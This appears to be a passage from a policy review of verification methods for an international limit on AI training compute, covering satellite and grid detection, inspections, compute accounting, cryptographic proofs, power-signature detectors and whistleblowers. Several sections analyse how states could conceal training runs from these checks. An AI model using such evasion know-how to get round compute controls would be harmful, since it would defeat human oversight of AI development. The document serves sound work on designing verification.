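Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody has concealed them, primarily by satellite. A site of that size usually sheds heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Its chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a lot of cooling is unusual. But 3% of several million buildings is still well over 100,000, so analysts would have to consider the size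 and position of the towers as well as their presence.

Cooling equipment does not distinguish smaller data centres from other buildings. Operators of sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Sites with 100 need only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side, but these also show only the outside of a building.

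The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW calls for similar caution, because a program that recognises 90% of large sites would find all of a sample of 20 about one time in eight.

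Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They regard the analysis as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, not that it is impossible below that, and they note that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. More worryingly, they do not think searchers can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to hide it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that researchers have hardly studied what concealment can achieve, so this range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

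The smallest of these sites could pass the MIRI draft's limit within days, and 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about five months. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore reasonable evidence against a hidden site with several hundred thousand chips, but almost no evidence against one with 290 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

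### Heat and exhaust

Thermal cameras on satellites measure infrared radiation, which analysts can use to calculate the temperature of roofs, ground and equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature changes little throughout the day, because data centres run and cool their chips constantly. Many other buildings warm up during working hours and cool down at night.

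How well thermal imaging works depends mainly on the size of the pixels. The American Landsat satellites record surface temperature in 100-metre pixels every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities. A data centre with 10 MW of chips would cover only a fraction of one such pixel. The company SatVu offers sharper thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, as DataCentreNews UK reported, and hopes that a future group of satellites could photograph a place up to 20 times a day. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image in which analysts could see which substations and cooling systems were under load. But a cryptocurrency mine gives off heat in much the same way as an AI data centre, so a thermal image can show that machines are running but not what they are computing.

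A search would be far easier if data centres warmed the land for kilometres around them, because coarse images of whole regions would then be enough. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) reported such warming. It used satellite temperatures on a 500-metre grid from 2004 to 2024 to compare the land around several thousand data centres with its own average over the preceding years. It found that the land was about 2°C warmer on average after a data centre opened, with some warming as far as 10 kilometres away.

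A later study of 12 data centres near Tokyo contradicts this. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the researchers used 13 years of thermal images to track the sites and compare them with control sites that had no data centre. Waste heat caused only minimal warming at night, when it should be easiest to notice. By day the ground was 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler than before, because modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replace. The researchers calculated that warming on the scale reported earlier would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the data centres can release.

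The Tokyo study covers far fewer sites, but its result is more believable because it used control sites and simple arithmetic supports it. If 10 MW of heat spread evenly over a 500-metre pixel, it would add 40 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 from the midday sun. Over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, it would add 0.03 watts per square metre. A Phoenix study reported by DW found temperature effects near a large data centre, but only up to about half a kilometre away. Thermal images are therefore most useful for checking buildings that searchers already suspect.

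Exhaust may also reveal sites that generate their own electricity. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas-fired power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a data centre that drew nearly a gigawatt in mid-2026. They used a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour, averaged its readings over two-week periods, and rotated the images so that the wind direction matched. They subtracted measurements from before the plant opened to separate its plume from other pollution in the urban area.

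Gauld and colleagues first detected the plant in December 2025. After February 2026 it emitted an average of 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times what they expected from its permit, which requires equipment to clean the exhaust. Their method would not have detected the plant at the permitted level of about 47 kg an hour. One of the world's largest AI data centres was visible this way only because most of its turbines lacked that equipment. The researchers also knew the plant's exact location beforehand.

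### Electricity use

A data centre that buys its electricity leaves a record with the utility company. Most businesses use much more power during the day than at night, while a cluster of AI chips can draw nearly the same amount around the clock. A high, flat load is therefore the pattern to look for, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many legitimate customers have one too. At 10 MW these include smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals, as well as 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size.

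Such lists are short enough for inspectors to check every entry. At 1 MW, the lists also include supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that the load alone no longer distinguishes a data centre. At 0.1 MW, they see no distinctive pattern.

Parshall, whose study appeared in November 2026, is more optimistic because he uses far more detailed data. He considers what a government could find if it had reliable readings from across its national grid. Much of his work concerns the smallest cluster that would matter under the MIRI draft, which has 16 H100s. In use, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW). Cooling adds roughly 60%, which brings the site to about 26 kW, compared with 1.2 kW for an average American household.

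A substation sends electricity out along feeder lines, each of which typically carries about 6 MW and serves many customers. The power entering a line equals the power its customers use plus a small loss, so a utility can compare the reading at the start of the line with the sum of the readings further down. This is a material balance for electricity, and it can be very precise. In data from the California Institute of Technology campus, the normal noise in the balance was 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW load switching on would stand out clearly even by day.

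Utilities have already used the method against illegal cannabis farms. By the early 2010s, growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to trace the electricity, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that a utility can locate loads of that size. But theft creates a gap between the electricity entering a line and the amount recorded by customers' meters. A cluster whose operator pays for its electricity creates no such gap, so the utility has to recognise the cluster's pattern of use on the operator's own meter.

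Parshall thinks a hidden cluster with its own electricity meter would be easy to find. A home could hardly use as much power as a cluster unnoticed, and only about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Inspectors could narrow these down by load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak, which is around 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a cluster that never stops. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kW, the share with a load factor above 0.9 was 0.8% in one measured sample and 0.002% in a national computer model. Applied to all 943,000 buildings, the first share would mean roughly 7,000 visits to innocent owners and the second fewer than 20. The measured sample was not representative, so the true number is uncertain, but even 7,000 visits would be manageable for a large country.

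### Random inspections of small sites

Training spread over many small sites weakens every method that depends on finding a large facility. It is also harder to detect on the grid if each cluster shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that masking a cluster takes a user with at least five times its load, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough to mask 16 chips. Inspectors couldn't tell from meter readings which of these sites had a hidden cluster, so they would have to visit a random sample.

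A training run of 10^26 FLOP, completed within two years, would need about 131 clusters of 16 H100s. If these were among 235,000 candidate sites, the sampling formula for hidden sites shows that inspectors would have to make about 5,300 visits over two years for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives Parshall's figures for three sizes of training run. The last column covers a harder case for inspectors, in which the clusters can be inside much larger premises.

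| Training run (FLOP) | Clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, less favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Under 3,000 inspections for a run of 10^26 FLOP would be a modest programme, but about 24,000 for a run of 10^25 would require an organisation nearly as active as OSHA. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more clusters, and inspectors have to find only one. They also need more people to install and repair the equipment, any of whom might report it.

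No plausible programme of random visits could enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, although it might enforce one a hundred times higher. At the computing speed that Parshall assumes, two clusters of 16 chips would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two among 235,000 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 182,000 sites in that time.

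Parshall's results also depend on assumptions that favour the inspectors: that the meter readings are not falsified, that the clusters take all their power from the grid, and, in the figures above, that an inspector who visits a site never overlooks the chips. If inspectors noticed the chips only half the time, they would need twice as many visits, or about 5,300 a year for 10^26 FLOP and 48,000 for 10^25. A cluster with its own power supply would not appear in the data. At 2,649 visits a year, the chance of finding a grid-powered cluster is about 77% after the first year and reaches 95% only at the end of the two-year period, when the training run is finishing.

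The MIRI draft lets anyone own a cluster of 16 chips without registering it, so finding one does not necessarily reveal a violation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the owner of one small cluster could deny doing anything forbidden. Inspectors would have to show that the cluster was working together with others. The more lawful clusters there are, the more often inspectors would have to investigate innocent owners.

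MIRI has responded by extending the registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because, in the type of training that Parshall considers, each cluster has to hold a complete copy of the model. MIRI calculates that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many clusters.

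Parshall's figures suggest that the memory limit helps least with smaller training runs, where random inspection is already weakest. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it raises the number of clusters from 131 to 298 and cuts the necessary inspections to 1,172 a year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, it raises the number of clusters only from 13 to 15, and inspectors would still need about 21,000 visits.

MIRI's other measures do not depend on the size of the model. They include the initial register of chips, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors might use traces of network traffic at one cluster to find the others.

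### Searching one's own territory and a rival's

A government looking for private violators at home can combine all of these methods by ordering utilities to hand over meter readings, sending inspectors into buildings, flying aircraft over them and reading building permits. Baker and colleagues would also ask the companies that supply data centres, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Domestic law sets some limits. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued over the practice. Parshall notes that American courts protect commercial customers less than households, so inspectors could get warrants for businesses more easily.

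A rival government has far fewer options. It can use satellites without permission, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to use aircraft, and it can get electricity data only if that country's utilities cooperate. Vibration sensors can detect even underground sites, but they have to be close to the target, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. A rival would therefore depend largely on satellites and its intelligence services. A government with trustworthy meters can search for clusters of 16 chips, while outsiders can be fairly confident of finding only sites about 600 times as large, and only if they are not concealed.

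Random inspections under the MIRI draft would do little to close this gap. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year. If China used all of them on randomly chosen sites from Parshall's 235,000 in the United States, it would have about a 2% chance over two years of finding one of the 131 clusters behind a run of 10^26 FLOP. A thorough American search would have a 95% chance of finding one, but China would have to trust the American government to report the result truthfully. That would not help if the government were responsible for the training.

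The two countries could make a domestic search more convincing by letting foreign inspectors choose some of the sites, join the visits, and check a sample of meters against their own instruments. Electricity records are somewhat hard to forge, because a false reading for one customer would not match the reading on the line that supplies it, so a government would have to falsify both. South Africa's separate accounts for each stage of uranium processing provided a similar check. However, a rival could also use detailed grid data to learn where military bases and vital factories get their power. A government that feared an attack would have good reason to withhold this data, much as Iran has withheld the location of its uranium, even if it had no hidden data centre.

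## Accounting for the work done by known chips

Inspectors who know where a cluster is must still rule out that its owner hid a forbidden training run among the permitted jobs. No instrument can record that a training run did not happen, but the owner can show what the chips did. If the declared work and confirmed idle time account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, too little is left for a forbidden run. This method is called compute accounting, and it uses the same reasoning that inspectors applied to the capacity of South Africa's enrichment plant.

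In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier confirms that the register is accurate, and the data centre then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s and runs them for 90 days at 40% of their peak rate. Their total work is

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

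If the verifier can confirm 97% of this, the unexplained 3% is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

That margin, three per cent of 90 days, is 65 hours, which is small by the standards of an ordinary data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 that imply one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the cluster in the example would have about 430 failures in 90 days. If each one stopped all the chips for nine minutes and nobody could confirm that the chips were idle, these stoppages would use up the margin.

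The 40% is also an assumption. If the chips could have run at 45% and the owner declared 40%, the difference over 90 days would be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the declared jobs should have run on that hardware, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem. They would look for declared jobs that took longer than necessary, chips that used more power than the jobs required, and physical measurements that don't fit the declared work.

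Larger clusters require more exact accounts. The table shows how much of a cluster's work over 90 days the verifier could leave unexplained under a strict limit and a loose one.

| H100s in the cluster | Work in 90 days (FLOP) | Share equal to 10^24 FLOP | Share equal to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2% | More than the total |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.32% | More than the total |
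| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.032% | 32% |

Rough accounts would be enough even for the largest sites if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of a million chips could hide a violation in about 42 minutes of unexplained work. Unexplained work also adds up across sites. Two clusters of 10,000 chips, each with 3% of its work unexplained, could together hide 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier would have to set a stricter margin for each site than for the country as a whole.

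### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work on checking such accounts draws on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes using model weights as evidence of what a chip was doing.

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a part of the weights and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes that firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, briefly freeze the chip at random moments, once every ten days on average. The firmware would then copy the chip's part of the weights to the owner's storage and calculate a digital fingerprint of that part, called a commitment. The chip would keep the commitment in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts.

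The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. The verifier receives only commitments to these files. For every snapshot, the owner must name the transcript of the run that produced it. The data and settings almost completely determine the weights, so it should be very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly the same millions of numbers. To make this harder still, Shavit suggests that owners commit to their settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain.

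Inspectors then choose chips at random and either visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They compare each chip's serial number with the register, read the stored commitments, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their built-in protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find.

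The number of inspections needed depends on how many of the owner's chips took part in the forbidden run. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips uses 4,030 of them for a year to complete a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having taken part, and a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot in a given month. It therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and about 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding evidence. Shavit's figures for other cases are below.

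| Size of training run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same formula, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 chip inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips, and about 1.5 million for a world stock of 20 million. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so the world would need up to 1,500 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Even with that many inspections, the 90% chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run looks like one from a permitted run.

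In the last step, the owner loads the full transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of isolated machines that both sides have reason to rely on. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training and checks that each one leads from one checkpoint to the next. It also checks that the run followed the agreed rules. The verifier learns the result but does not see the weights, data or code.

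Shavit's scheme is a design, and it requires the verifier to trust the chip's security features and the company that signs its firmware. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are trustworthy enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component made by Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective technologies. Designers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing just 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

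The firmware also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips from logging until someone solves this problem. The accounts can't cover exempt chips, and in a cluster of 10,000 chips, exempting 300 would use up almost the entire margin under the MIRI limit.

### Repeating parts of the declared work

Shavit took the idea of repeating short stretches of training from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. A verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. The two never match exactly because tiny rounding differences between machines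 accumulate, so the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough.

Sampling works well against crude forgeries. If 1% of the stretches in a record are false, a verifier who repeats 298 of them at random has a 95% chance of hitting at least one false stretch. But other researchers soon produced forged records that passed the original test, and more samples don't help when every stretch of a forgery passes. Shavit describes the methods of 2023 as rules of thumb without a proof of security.

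A treaty makes the problem harder. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop an outsider, who has only the finished weights and the unordered training data, from claiming someone else's model. A state that wants to disguise its own training run can start from the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

According to Baker and colleagues, repeating samples of the declared work shows that it would produce the declared result, but the verifier also needs conditions that rule out other ways of arriving at the same record. Shavit, for example, requires every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise, an owner could present one long run as several short ones.

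Compute accounting also makes forgery harder, because an owner whose chips are nearly all accounted for has little spare capacity for it. But the accounts are only as reliable as the records they are based on, so a flaw in either check makes the other less reliable.

More exact repetition would also make forgery harder. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this in a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that training can also be made exactly repeatable, with an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s.

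Researchers can already repeat samples of training on their own machines, but a cluster that two rival states would both trust to do this has only been proposed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure the computers, while the prover guards the building and controls what leaves it. Of all the accounting methods, this one puts the most at risk, because complete weights, data and code have to enter the cluster. The verifier may also need the same type of chip as the prover, perhaps from the prover's own factories. Imitating the chip in software would avoid this need, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

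### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to check a computation without a shared cluster. The prover runs the computation on secret data and produces a short mathematical certificate that it did so correctly. Anyone can check the certificate, which reveals nothing else about the data. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the prover's chips.

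So far, these proofs work only for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles performance figures for several systems. One of them, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, though the verifier can check the proof in 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 66,000 times as many parameters as that network.

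Training is hard to prove partly because it is long and each step depends on the one before, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Smaller changes to a model are easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that proves one step in about 17 seconds when the developer trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) restricts its proof to added weights, which makes it about ten times smaller than a proof that covers every weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving the full training of a frontier model would multiply the cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $1 million training run would cost $500 billion to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also calls the prover's cost the main obstacle and argues that reducing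 it will take specialised hardware as well as better proof methods.

Liang and colleagues avoid this computational burden by proving how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. From measurements of the separate parts of the calculation, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model may be able to do. It does not show how the developer trained the model or how much computation that took, so it cannot help account for the work done by known chips.

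Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs of full training could become practical if the developer only had to prove random samples. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and the model's structure before training, and to intermediate results at every step. A device on the network records what the machines send each other, so that the developer can't invent a run. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that the committed calculation produced the recorded values.

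They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the training has to be exactly repeatable. Producing the proofs would cost extra. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, such as DeepSeek-V3, so it would have to be extended considerably to fit current practice.

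Even a perfect proof that took little compute would show only that a declared run took place as described. An owner could prove ten lawful runs and not declare an eleventh. To rule that out, the verifier would still have to add up the proved work and compare it with the total work the chips could have done.

### Recording the traffic of a cluster

A verifier can record the requests and data that enter a data centre, and the results that leave it, without touching the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The gateway calculates commitments to all the data passing through and sends only these to the verifier, while the prover stores the data. The verifier can later pick any commitment and require the prover to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives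 the recorded output.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any software, give each side its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The prover can confirm that only commitments reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. Both sides contribute to each random number the gateway needs, so neither can choose it. Both still have to trust the guards, cameras and inspections that ensure there is no other connection.

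The gateway cannot detect a secret computation inside the cluster. It is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed, though how far it can limit that is a separate problem. It helps with the accounts by establishing how much declared work came out. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. If the recorded traffic contained only 1,800 tokens per chip per second, a tenth of the capacity, equal to 20,000 chips, would need another explanation. If those chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak rate, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours.

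Nobody has demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical data-centre link. They expect a small team of engineers could build a first device in a few months, since other industries already use most of the components.

Taps between the machines inside a cluster would reveal much more, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only samples. No one yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced components. Taps inside a cluster would also handle far more sensitive data than a gateway that passes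 on only commitments, and both sides would have to examine the devices closely before trusting them.

An agreement could instead reduce how much work needs explaining. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing clusters into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange in ordinary training. One group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 228 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The verifier would need access to the cables but not to any code, and the hardware would need only minor changes. However, training methods that require less communication would make this arrangement less effective.

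### Power meters

A power meter can detect training without access to any data. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the site's consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' requests don't share a rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

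*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts as individual chips slow down or overheat. The program divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and searches for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually. Astronomers use the same technique to look for continuous gravitational waves.

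When the operator made no attempt to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, at a false alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, which ordinary equipment can easily do.

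Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of concealing training. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector still caught 87% of the runs concealed this way. If a verifier initially saw a 10% chance that a site was training in secret, a day without an alarm would lower that to about 1.4%, even if the operator used this method.

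More time would not necessarily catch the rest, because the five-minute periods within one run resemble each other. If the periods were independent, a detector that succeeded in 27% of them would almost never fail over a day's 288 periods. But for 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up at all.

Concealment also took more computation. In an experiment with a small language model, the most effective method needed 93% more to reach the same quality. If that held for large models, the 9 × 10^23 FLOP left unexplained in the example of 10,000 chips could train a model only as good as an open run would produce with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The meter and the accounts therefore reinforce each other, because an operator who hides training from the meter has more computation to hide from the accounts. However, the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters, far fewer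 than frontier models have.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data. They based their model of training power on published measurements, but had to construct the model of ordinary use themselves because companies keep readings from whole facilities secret. The real false alarm rate could therefore be quite different, and a verifier would have to set the threshold again at each site, using readings from periods known to be free of training. Tests on real hardware exist only at much closer range. Kimpson and colleagues report that a probe around the power cables of a single chip, where a verifier would rarely have access, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

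The detector also responds to any other load with a similar rhythm. Scientific software and large batches of requests processed together can produce one, and on one chip the power controller itself produced a regular oscillation. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the records for that period and perhaps rerun some of the work. Where an agreement permits small training runs, the detector would flag those too, and the rhythm does not show how large a run is. Total energy use sets only a loose limit on how much computation the chips could have done.

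The meter requires little trust because the verifier owns and seals it, and the operator never has to supply data. It reveals when a site is busy and something about the timing of its jobs, but no weights, code or customer data. However, the operator controls the equipment between the meter and the chips. If that equipment includes power storage that smooths the load for the grid, the verifier would need a second meter closer to the chips.

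Meters could also help find undeclared chips inside a declared building. Parshall suggests comparing the power the grid delivers to a site with the power meters record inside it, though he leaves the details to future work. The comparison would have to be quite precise, because the 290 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would draw roughly 3% of the power of a 10 MW site, at about 1 kilowatt each.

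### Why the accounts cannot reach back

All of these methods cover only the time after someone sets them up. If a company commits today to its logs for last year, nobody can alter them later without being noticed, but the company could have fabricated them before committing. Meters and taps have no readings from before their installation. The chips keep no history, and many older ones lack the features that Shavit's snapshots require.

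Repeating a past training run on a trusted cluster can show that the declared data and settings lead to the declared weights, but not when the training took place or what else the chips did that year. At 40% of their peak rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 100 training runs at the MIRI limit.

The accounts therefore need an opening balance. The parties could register commitments to every model they have on the first day, and allow later training to start only from one of these or from a fresh random seed. If an owner then trained an unregistered older model further on monitored chips, a snapshot could expose weights with no permitted origin. Shavit thinks snapshots could similarly identify models in ordinary use. But an old model that stays off the monitored chips would never appear in the accounts, and evidence that it existed would have to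 come from people or from records that others kept at the time.

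## Witnesses, records and consistency checks

The people who worked on a training run before monitoring began still know about it, and the companies that sold the chips, electricity and data probably kept their invoices. A verifier would have to base its first judgement about a party's past mainly on these witnesses and records.

### Who would know

Many people help build a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build, maintain and guard data centres, as well as suppliers' employees and the staff who handle contracts and payments. Even an accountant who knows nothing about AI may remember paying for a building that the declaration doesn't mention.

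A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way to report what they know. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, employees can help expose a violation without realising that they have seen one. Each employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a closely supervised computer, and tells the verifier whether they are accurate. For example, an engineer who had trained a model would notice if the declaration left it out.

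An ordinary tip line would be little use to employees whose government monitors their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. If the prover sent impostors or left people out, the real employees who came could report it. The two sides would agree on the topics in advance, and employees could describe a violation but not hand over weights or code.

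Reporting often harms the person who does it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, often alongside others. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend a ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting, witness protection when violence is threatened, and visas for foreign whistleblowers.

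They also recommend rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, where a whistleblower may give up a very lucrative career. A treaty would need a different source of money, such as a fund the parties set up in advance, because a state that breaks the treaty may never pay a fine. Rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone else can confirm. Checking allegations takes a lot of staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people.

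All 30 whistleblowers exposed something, so their cases can't show how often people who know of wrongdoing keep quiet. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. A training run takes months, so a whistleblower is more likely to expose one afterwards than to stop it.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability q of reporting it within a year. The probability that at least one does so is

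P(report) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 200 people know of a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A year without a report would then lower a 10% prior probability of a violation to about 1.5%.

The result depends heavily on q, and 1% is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders exposed: the American surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. The table shows the chance of at least one report within a year at these rates and at 1%.

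| People who know | q = 1% | q = 0.0245% | q = 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 200 | 87% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 22% | 0.4% |

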